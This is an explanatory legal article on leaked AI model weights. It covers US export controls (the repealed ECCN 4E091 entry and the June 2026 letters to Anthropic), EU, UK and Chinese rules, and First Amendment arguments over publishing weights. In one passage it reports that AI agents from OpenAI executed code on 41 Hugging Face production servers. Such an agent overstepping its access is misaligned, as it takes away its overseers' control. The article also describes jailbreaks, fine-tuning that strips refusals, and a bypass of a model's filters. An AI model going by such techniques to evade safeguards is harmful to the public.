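# Leaked AI Model Weights: Export Controls, Sanctions, Licences and Duties to Notify

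## What can leak, how it leaves, and who is affected

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A company that builds a leading model usually keeps them on its own guarded servers, or on rented ones, and sells access over the internet, so customers use the model without holding the file. If a copy gets out, several bodies of law can apply to it at once: export control, sanctions, trade secret and copyright law, data protection, and newer rules on dangerous AI incidents. Lawyers in these fields think of the file differently. Most of the rules aimed specifically at weights are American, but a leak can affect people anywhere.

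### The weight file

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and a weight is the strength of one connection between two units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training sets the weights. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts them, and it repeats this over a very large number of examples. The finished weights are stored in a file as an enormous list of numbers.

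To run the model, anyone with a usable copy of that list needs only computing power and the model's architecture, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND. The architecture is the layout of the network, which many engineers know and which an attacker might work out from the structure of the weights. Running a model costs far less than training one. In 2024, RAND put the cost of use at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), against a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. This gap explains why anyone would steal the file. The copy does not have to contact the developer's servers, and the developer has no key to withhold unless the copy taken was encrypted.

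Someone who takes the weights also escapes most of the safeguards. Input and output filters, logs and the power to close an account belong to the service the developer runs around the model, so a copy of the weights comes without them. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, but a fairly small amount of further training can undo that. *Beyond the Binary (2026)*, a study of open-weight models, lists such retraining alongside "jailbreaking", which means wording a request so that the model fails to refuse it.

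No one can recall model weights once they have leaked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about models that developers release on purpose, and it applies equally to stolen ones. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users from finding it but doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or uploaded elsewhere. The developer also can't fix a flaw in those copies, as it could on its own service. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the same loss of control and argues that after publication export controls can work only at particular chokepoints.

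The terms "closed-weight" and "open-weight" describe who may have a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may download and change. In the first four, which include ordinary chatbots and paid interfaces for programmers, the developer keeps the weights. A leak moves a closed-weight model toward the open end of this scale without the developer's consent, and often without the documents and terms of use that come with a deliberate release.

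Model weights are a discrete file, so a company can keep them in one place, restrict who reads them, and compare a suspect copy with the original after a suspected leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which spread across code, chat messages and people's memories. The paper adds that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

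### Defensive data sets

A defensive data set contains material for testing or protecting AI systems, such as malware samples, reports of software vulnerabilities, logs from security incidents, or attack transcripts. An attack transcript records someone's attempt to make a model break its rules and the model's replies. It may also note whether the attempt worked.

The source of the material matters as much as its content. A developer's staff may write some of the attacks, and outside testers may supply others under contract. More can come from customer conversations that automated filters flag as possible attacks. Filters make mistakes, so an archive of attacks can include a nurse's question about overdoses or a programmer's question about a bug in an employer's code. Incident logs raise a similar problem because they may contain passwords, internal addresses and the names of people who were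 using the system.

Anyone who has such an archive can search it for the attempts that succeeded and repeat them without special hardware. Some items stay dangerous longer than others. A vulnerability report is much less dangerous once users have installed the fix, but a customer's confidential prompt remains sensitive for as long as the customer cares about keeping it private.

### Ways out

The same file can leave in several ways. The main legal differences are who moved it, whether that person had permission to hold it, and whether anyone meant it to leave.

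Model weights can leak through theft by outsiders. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack in nine groups, from exploiting known holes in unpatched software to wiretaps, bribery and armed break-in. It is hard to say how often such attacks succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this offers limited reassurance because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

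In insider copying, an employee or contractor uses a login they were given for work to copy the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about many things, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. One of RAND's remedies is to narrow what a login permits. Most people who use the weights never need to read the whole file, so the company can give them an interface that lets them run the model but not copy the weights.

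Weights can also be posted by accident, without any theft. A misconfigured storage server or a forgotten copy in a less secure place can expose the file to anyone who finds the address. Both weaknesses are also on RAND's list, because attackers look for them. The first person to download the file may not know that it was secret.

Weights can also leak when a developer licenses them to researchers or early customers on terms that forbid sharing, and a recipient shares them anyway. This is the best-documented route. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. In both cases, outsiders first received the file with the company's agreement. These leaks were breaches of terms, not thefts, so they are consistent with the finding that nobody has confirmed a theft.

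The newest route is for an AI agent, a program that uses a model to take actions on computers, to move the data itself. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use (2026)* lists insider threats and the unauthorised copying of weights under separate headings, and treats outside hackers and state-sponsored intruders separately from both. Agents have already entered systems they should not have. In 2026, agents from OpenAI executed code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Much of the law on theft and export depends on what a person knew or intended, which makes it awkward to apply when the immediate actor isn't a person.

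In distillation, a rival copies a model by putting many questions to it through its normal interface and training a new model on the answers. RAND includes this among the threats to weights, but it is not a leak in the sense used here because the rival never obtains the weight files.

### The parties

The developer is the obvious victim of a leak and also has most of the duties. A leak can also affect the cloud host, whose machines may hold the file; customers, whose prompts the developer has kept; and data suppliers, such as testing firms that wrote attacks under contract. It can affect the people described in the data too, since a customer's prompt may concern a patient or employee. Many of these people have no contract with any of the other parties. The remaining parties are whoever took the weights and those who later downloaded them, who range from people who know exactly what they have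 to people who clicked on a link.

Two incidents from autumn 2026 show how many companies can stand between a breach and the people it affects, though neither report describes stolen weights. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and that the intruders reached data sets as well as invoices. Notion, which makes workplace software and used Fireworks as a supplier, then announced that the breaches had affected some of its own customers. A break-in at a company three steps away could therefore harm a person who typed into Notion. In the second incident, attackers stole prompts from three AI hosting firms. OpenRouter, which passes its users'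 requests to many such firms, responded by making 125 endpoints, the connections through which requests travel, ineligible for its "Zero Data Retention" option (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026).

Each party in such a chain may have a duty to notify the next. The company that first learns of a leak often has no direct contact with the people the leak harms most.

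### Legal terms

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of US civilian and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an *export* to include any actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, "in any manner", so a transfer can count even if nothing is sold. A *deemed export* occurs when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The rules treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing the material on a screen can count as a release if the foreign person can learn the technology from it. The deemed export definition does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

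An item can be "subject to the EAR" and still not need a licence. BIS keeps a control list, whose entries carry codes called ECCNs. Any item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classed as *EAR99*. EAR99 items need no licence for most destinations, but they generally need one for embargoed countries and listed parties.

In a *sanctions listing*, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) names a person, company or group. Americans must then freeze any of that party's property they hold and, with some exceptions, stop dealing with the party. The Commerce Department's BIS has its own lists, such as the Entity List, but a listing there triggers an export licence requirement and does not freeze property.

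A *trade secret* is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's security is therefore part of its legal case. *Personal data*, in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so a prompt that names no one can still qualify if its details identify someone. A *legal hold* is an instruction to keep documents and data, which can include files a company would like to delete, because litigation or an investigation is under way or expected.

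The word "licence" has two meanings in this field. An *export licence* is a government's permission to send an item abroad, and a *use licence* is a rights holder's permission to use a file. A customer with full rights to use a model may still need BIS's permission to send it to another country, and a government permit gives nobody a right to copy a company's property. Use licences are unusually important here because copyright is a poor fit for model weights. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* says that control over copying has passed, almost by accident, to the terms of service of the company that deploys the model. Such terms bind only the people who accepted them, so they do not bind a stranger who downloads a leaked copy.

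### An invented case

Suppose a developer in California has a closed model with one trillion parameters (treated here as weights). Each is stored in two bytes, so the file is 2 terabytes (TB). The developer used 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train the model. A contractor copies the file to a server abroad, along with an archive of 200,000 attack transcripts that includes prompts from European customers. Ten days later, someone posts both publicly.

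The sizes are realistic, and they affect whether a leak is noticed and who can use the weights. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 2 TB of weights would take about four and a half hours to send, long enough for a watchful network team to notice. If each transcript takes up 10 kilobytes, the archive of 200,000 comes to 2 gigabytes and would take about 16 seconds. Just holding the weights in memory would take 25 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. That rules out most hobbyists, at least until someone posts a compressed version, but very few companies or governments.

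The training figure matters legally because it is twice the threshold in ECCN 4E091, a control-list entry that covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, so the legal answer could depend on the date of the copying. It could also depend on the contractor's nationality and the country where the server is located. The example doesn't specify any of these three facts.

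What the developer should do first depends on which of five views it takes of the leak. If it sees the weights as controlled technology, it should establish where the server is and who has had access, because those facts determine whether the transfer needed an export licence and what to tell BIS. If it sees them as information that anyone may publish, it should check whether the files are already public, since the EAR exclude published information and software. If it sees them as its property, it would go to court at once for an order against the contractor and the server's operator, hoping to get it within the ten days while the weights are still secret. If it sees the leak as a loss of other people's data, the 2 TB file can wait while staff work out whose prompts are in the archive and which regulators and customers they must notify. If it sees the leak as a public-safety incident, it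 should first tell the authorities who would have to deal with misuse what the model can do without its safeguards.

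## The view that weights are controlled technology

Governments have long required permission to send certain goods and knowledge abroad, such as machine tools that can shape missile parts and the know-how to use them. People who put leaked weights in the same class care more about which country or armed group can now run the model than about who owns the file or whose data was used to train it.

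The United States adopted this view in export rules in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce them, and repealed them in November 2026. For eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department used a private letter to control two of Anthropic's models far more tightly than the rules had.

### The security case

The US government made its fullest case for controlling weights in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS reasoned that a hostile state or group could find or reconstruct a model's architecture, but would need thousands of advanced chips running for months to train its own weights, and BIS already restricted exports of those chips. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights can skip that training.

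Weights are in one respect harder to control than older strategic goods such as machine tools, because one diverted file can be copied thousands of times. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights and, with them, potentially permanent access to all its capabilities.

In January 2025, the claim about what such a model could do was largely a forecast. BIS cited intelligence and homeland-security assessments that AI might help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and might support powerful cyberattacks. It expected the next generation of models to lower the barriers to both significantly. The forecast has held up for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

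An export licence requirement can't by itself prevent theft, because thieves don't apply for licences. BIS therefore limited where developers could store weights abroad and set security standards for that storage, reasoning that every export adds to the risk of theft. It expressly put no new restriction on customers abroad sending questions to a model on an American server.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

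The AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the control list. In the list's codes, 4 stands for computers and E for technology (software entries have a D), so BIS classified weights as technology. The entry covered a model's "parameters", meaning any value learned during training.

The entry covered a model if its developer had used 10^26 or more operations to train it. BIS counted later fine-tuning towards the total, but not collecting and curating data. It used computation as a proxy for capability because, for a given architecture, more computation tends to produce a better model, and it said it would consider better measures if any appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and foreign companies offered their own, so controlling them would have achieved little. But BIS itself attributed the lead of closed models partly to private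 techniques that get more capability from the same computation, and as techniques improve, dangerous models can appear below a fixed threshold.

BIS excluded open-weight models from the controls because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. The exclusion also covered people who downloaded a published model and trained it further, provided they added no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

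BIS also excluded weaker closed models. The control did not cover a model's weights if the developer had used less computation than it would take to match the best published model on a range of common benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would have a motive to divert a model weaker than one they could download. The threshold could therefore rise as better models were published. If someone had published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the invented developer's file, at 2 × 10^26, would have dropped out of the entry that day without any action by BIS. Developers could judge for themselves whether they qualified, or ask BIS for a ruling.

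For weights that remained within the entry, an exporter needed an export licence for every destination in the world, allies included. BIS would presume approval for 18 partners, among them Canada, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and ten EU countries. For everywhere else it would presume denial. (Elsewhere in the preamble BIS wrote that it would presume denial for every application, but its detailed account of the licensing policy makes the exception for partners.)

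Many transfers to partners would not have needed an individual licence, because BIS created an exception for companies with headquarters in those countries. Such companies could also hold weights in most other places, though not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The exception came with security conditions, which appear in an archived copy of the regulations, AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Companies had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, run a programme against insider threats, and cap the rate at which data could leave through any interface to the weights. If someone could extract the whole file through an interface within six months, the company had to limit that interface to a tightly defined set of functions, such as answering queries. Extracting the 2 TB file in the invented case within six months would require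 about 127 kilobytes a second, which almost any ordinary network connection exceeds.

These conditions might have done more against theft than the licence requirement itself, but they applied only to exports. They set no standard for weights that a developer kept in the United States, such as the file that the invented contractor copied in California.

BIS also claimed authority over some weights that had never been in the United States, using a *foreign-direct-product rule*, which makes a foreign-made item subject to US export law because of the American technology used to produce it. If a company trained a 10^26 model abroad on advanced chips or servers that were subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too. A French developer that trained such a model near Paris would have needed a US export licence to send it to a Brazilian customer, even if it had done some further training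 on other machines.

When a cloud provider rents out computers for training, the customer ends up with the weights. BIS therefore told American providers to treat it as a red flag if a customer training a model covered by 4E091, or that customer's ultimate parent company, had its headquarters outside the partner countries. In that case, the provider should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, either apply for an export licence or tell the customer that one was necessary. A provider that ignored red flags risked liability for aiding and abetting a violation.

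BIS waived the deemed export requirement for people employed by companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country, so a foreign engineer at the California developer could have worked with the weights without an export licence. It is less clear whether an outside contractor counted as "employed".

### Eighteen months without enforcement

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce any part of the rule and planned to rescind it.

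The announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement's status. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that Commerce published two versions of the press release, one saying it had "announced" the rescission and the other that it had "initiated" it. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO accepted this and concluded in May 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect.

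GAO has no power to cancel an agency's policy, so exporters still faced a binding rule that the government had said it would not enforce. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to weigh the risk in deciding how far to comply. A cautious developer might have followed 4E091 anyway, because a later administration could treat violations differently.

### The letters to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong filters and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before any export or transfer of either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce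 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

This was an *is-informed letter*, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence for specified exports, issued without a general rule. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The government did not publish it, but a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

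Anthropic had around 90 minutes to respond, according to a customer's later court complaint reported in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic disputed the danger. When it tested other models, several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found according to Amazon's report. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. These were the company's own tests, and they covered one way around the filters, not what the underlying model can do without filters, which would matter far more in a leak. Mayer Brown thought BIS did have a factual basis for seeing a risk, given the offensive capabilities reported for these models.

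According to Mayer Brown, Commerce relied on two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to tell a company that it needs an export licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce did not rely on 4E091, which was still in the regulations at the time. That entry would have been little use for this purpose because BIS had written it to exclude remote access.

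Both grounds fitted awkwardly. The military-intelligence provision applies to named countries, yet Commerce used it to require an export licence for every foreign person worldwide. Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The interim-control power concerns "technology", which the law defines as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce never identified the item and had not previously treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

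A further objection was that BIS had told companies, in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that giving foreigners remote access to computing or software on a US server is not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this applies only if the foreign users cannot download the software and do not receive any code, software licence key or controlled technology. Anthropic's customers typed questions and read answers, which looks like the same situation. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown took this as a sign that BIS did not already have that power.

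This is a strong objection to the letter, but it would not help someone who moved the actual weights. The opinions depend on the foreign user never receiving the software, whereas in a leak the recipient gets the whole file. Commerce would have had a stronger position if it had limited the letter to copies of the weights. Even then, an is-informed letter binds the company that receives it, so a contractor who had never heard of the letter, or a stranger who downloaded the file, would not have been "informed".

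On 26 June, Lutnick signed a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day with a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

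Legion LegalTech, a start-up that had built its litigation software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, according to Mayer Brown and The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, and that it had a contractual right to use the model (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion's lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, once access returned. No judge in the case ruled on either of Commerce's grounds, so Commerce can still use both.

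### US controls in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, stating that the earlier rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's analysis lists the removal of 4E091, the entry for model weights, and no new entry to replace it. The foreign-direct-product rule for weights applied only to items in 4E091, so it no longer covers anything. The French developer near Paris no longer needs US permission merely because it trained on American-designed chips.

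Weights from a US developer are still subject to the EAR unless someone has published them. A general-purpose model most likely now counts as EAR99, the residual class. A model built for a narrower purpose might match another entry on the control list. One such entry covers software specially designed to deliver or control intrusion tools, although a general model that is good at hacking does not obviously fit. The repeal also reopened the question of whether weights are technology or software. BIS had classed them as technology by giving the repealed entry an E. Whether giving weights to a foreign employee in the United States counts as a deemed export could depend on this classification.

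For an EAR99 file, the destination, recipient and purpose matter more than the contents. The main embargoed destinations are Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine. Sending weights there generally requires permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or, for Iran, from the Treasury. For organisations on the Entity List, the export licence requirement usually covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. In September 2025 BIS expanded the requirement to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027, so for now sending weights to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company does not require a licence solely because of that ownership. Treasury sanctions apply separately.

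An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the weights will serve a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme, or a military intelligence service in countries such as China and Russia. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. The broader rule on ordinary military use covers everything subject to the EAR when the destination is Russia or Belarus, but for China it covers only selected items from the control list, which do not include EAR99 files.

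BIS can also send more letters. When the government lifted the June controls, it did not give up the powers it had claimed. Mayer Brown suggested the more orderly method of publishing a control in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for newly recognised technologies, so that every developer would know which capabilities concern the government. Until BIS does something similar, a developer may find out only from a letter that its weights have become controlled.

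Models built for weapons come under different rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. ITAR covers military equipment and directly related technical data and software. Weights trained to guide a missile could fall under ITAR however small the model, because ITAR sets no computation threshold. The developer would then need the department's approval before sharing them with any foreign person, even inside the United States. ITAR also requires anyone who knows, or has reason to know, of an actual or proposed transfer to China or another proscribed country to tell the State Department immediately. A general-purpose model doesn't legally become a weapon just because an army uses it. A model fine-tuned on controlled weapon designs is a harder case, since it is unclear when weights count as technical data about the designs they were trained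 on.

The rest of the November rule concerns chips, and it does little about a leaked model. It requires an export licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100, a common chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, scores about 15,800. The 25 H100s needed to hold the invented model would total about 395,000, or 3 per cent of the threshold. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips overseas to run a stolen copy without bringing the data centre near the threshold.

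### The EU, the UK and China

None of the three has had an entry like 4E091. In the EU, Regulation 2021/821 requires authorisation to export the dual-use items listed in its Annex I, and the November 2025 update of that list had no entry for general-purpose model weights. The regulation could easily accommodate one, because its definition of export includes sending software or technology out of the EU electronically or making it available electronically to people outside. On that wording, posting a controlled file where people outside the EU can open it could be an export even if nobody has downloaded it.

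The EU controls unlisted items mainly by their use. Under Article 4, an exporter needs authorisation if a national authority informs it that an item may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it to the authority. Article 9 lets a member state add its own controls for reasons of public security or human rights, as the Netherlands has done for chip-making machines, so a single government could put model weights on a national list. The regulation has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule, so a developer in Munich can show weights to a foreign engineer in its own office without exporting them.

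In Great Britain, the Export Control Order 2008 covers electronic transfers of controlled software and technology as well as physical shipments. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. In April 2024 the British government added national entries for quantum computers and some chip technology, but none for model weights. The government can also require an export licence for unlisted items with a military use in an embargoed country, and since 2022 it has treated China as embargoed for this purpose. The order also applies to some transfers within the UK, so a person who knows that technology is for weapons of mass destruction abroad may need a licence to pass it to someone else in the country.

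China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export covers several kinds of AI but does not list weights as such. The restricted technologies include speech synthesis, interactive AI interfaces and personalised recommendation based on data analysis. The government added the last of these in August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. To export a restricted technology, a company must get preliminary approval before substantive negotiations begin, and then a licence from the commerce authorities.

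The Chinese catalogue classifies models by what they do, whereas the American entry classified them by computation. The weights of a modest recommendation system could therefore need a Chinese export licence, while a very large chatbot might not be covered. This is consistent with Chinese companies regularly publishing large general-purpose models. The catalogue's governing rules define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, which fits a business deal much better than a theft or an accidental upload.

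### The invented file on two dates

On 1 June 2025, the California developer's unpublished weights fell under 4E091 because training them had taken twice the threshold amount of computation. The exclusion for weaker models did not apply, because no known open-weight model had needed nearly that much. Meta had reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest known open-weight training run. The promise not to enforce had come nineteen days before 1 June, and the compliance date had passed two weeks before.

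Today the same file is most likely EAR99. The table shows how this affects a sender who transfers the weights openly, has no special knowledge of how the recipient will use them, and has received no letter from BIS.

| Recipient | 1 June 2025 | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | Export licence exception available | No export licence needed |
| Indian company in India | Export licence needed; BIS would presume denial | No export licence needed |
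| Unlisted Chinese company in China | Export licence needed; BIS would presume denial | No export licence needed |
| Company on the Entity List | Export licence needed | Export licence usually needed |
| Anyone in North Korea | Export licence needed | Export licence needed |

The security conditions on the German company's exception would not have applied until 15 January 2026, so the company could have received the file in June 2025 without meeting them. The third row changed most. Under 4E091, sending one of the world's most capable closed models to a Chinese company would almost certainly have been unlawful. Such a transfer now generally needs no export licence unless the sender knows of a forbidden use, the recipient is on a list, or BIS has written to the developer.

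If the contractor's secret copying counts as an export, which is a separate question, its date still matters because repealing a rule does not normally excuse violations committed while it was in force. The general time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so BIS could in theory pursue a transfer made on 1 June 2025 until mid-2030. Such a case would be hard to bring because the government had told exporters beforehand that it would not enforce the rule.

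## The view that weights are information anyone may publish

The EAR stop applying to most technology and software once the material is public. Many open-source developers, academic researchers and civil-liberties lawyers want to keep that rule. They see an openly posted weight file as closer to a journal article than to a machine tool, and they argue that the US Constitution would limit any attempt to control it.

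### The exclusion for published material

Under *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR), unclassified technology or software is "published", and so outside the EAR, when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include publication through open subscriptions, public libraries, open conferences and websites. The rule also covers manuscripts, algorithms and computer-readable data sets that a researcher sends to a co-author or journal reviewer, at home or abroad, intending them to become public if accepted.

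These are the ordinary channels of scholarship and publishing, and the exclusion keeps export officials from regulating them. The exclusion also has a practical reason, since an export licence requirement can't stop a foreign government from getting a file that anyone can download.

Price doesn't matter under the current wording, provided anyone who wants the material can buy it. Under earlier guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), sellers of software and databases needed no export licence if they charged no more than the cost of production and distribution. There was a separate allowance for material in public libraries.

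The condition about further dissemination matters more for AI. A developer that gives weights to approved researchers who promise not to share them has not published them. Many open-weight models come with licences that let anyone pass the file on but forbid certain uses, and weights released on such terms probably still count as published. EU export law has a similar exclusion and, unlike the American text, states that copyright restrictions do not take material out of the public domain.

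The exclusion has two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, and so do files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. The gun exception is the closest precedent for controlling published weights, because people mostly feed these files to a machine rather than read them, and BIS controls them because of what the machine can then make.

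### Why the 2025 rule left open weights alone

BIS could have written a third exception when it added ECCN 4E091 for advanced closed models, but it judged that, for the time being, open models did more good than harm. As a result, in 2025 a developer needed an export licence to send a covered file to one company in India but, on the wording of the rules, could post the same file publicly without one. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that law firms and policy analysts have recognised this gap since January 2025 and that nobody has found a clearly workable way to close it.

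A unilateral control would also have had limited effect. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, pointed out that the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too.

The objection on security grounds is that publication can't be undone. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can, after very little testing, freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. It also doubts that use licences help much, citing reports that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited this. On this view, the exclusion suits a journal article much better than a file of model weights, because the article's reader still needs skill and equipment, while the file supplies much of the skill. BIS can amend the regulation if it comes to agree, but the First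 Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, would be harder to overcome.

### What the encryption courts decided

The constitutional argument comes from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a strategic good. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed an export licence for all three.

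A trial court ruled for Bernstein, and a panel of Ninth Circuit appeal judges agreed in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The panel reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code can also control a computer, but the panel answered that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" does not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have.

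The panel then treated the export licence requirement as a *prior restraint*, an order that stops speech before it happens, which American courts almost always distrust. Under an earlier Supreme Court case, *Freedman v. Maryland*, a licensing scheme for speech must have a short, fixed time limit, prompt review by a court, and a rule that the censor must go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules failed this test because officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but there was no time limit after a referral, and the rules allowed no judicial review of the final decision.

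The well-known *Bernstein* opinion binds no court, including those in California, where the invented developer is based. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but that group never ruled.

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But they also said that courts should consider what code can do when deciding how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The judges sent the case back without striking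 down the export rules, because the record didn't settle this and the government had meanwhile changed the rules.

A year later another appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, so showing that a file is speech does not settle whether a court can stop its publication.

### Whether weights resemble source code

The comparison fails because both encryption courts relied on the fact that people write and read code, and people do not write or read weights. Reading the invented model's trillion numbers at one a second would take almost 32,000 years, and the reader would learn nothing about how the model behaves. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies the Supreme Court's usual test for expressive conduct. Raw weights generally fail both parts of the test, which asks whether someone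 meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience was likely to understand it.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares weights to object code. The trial court in *Bernstein* was willing to protect object code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, read the appeal panel as refusing to protect it, but Rozenshtein is right that the panel expressly left the question open. So no appeal ruling in *Bernstein* either supports or rules out protection for weights.

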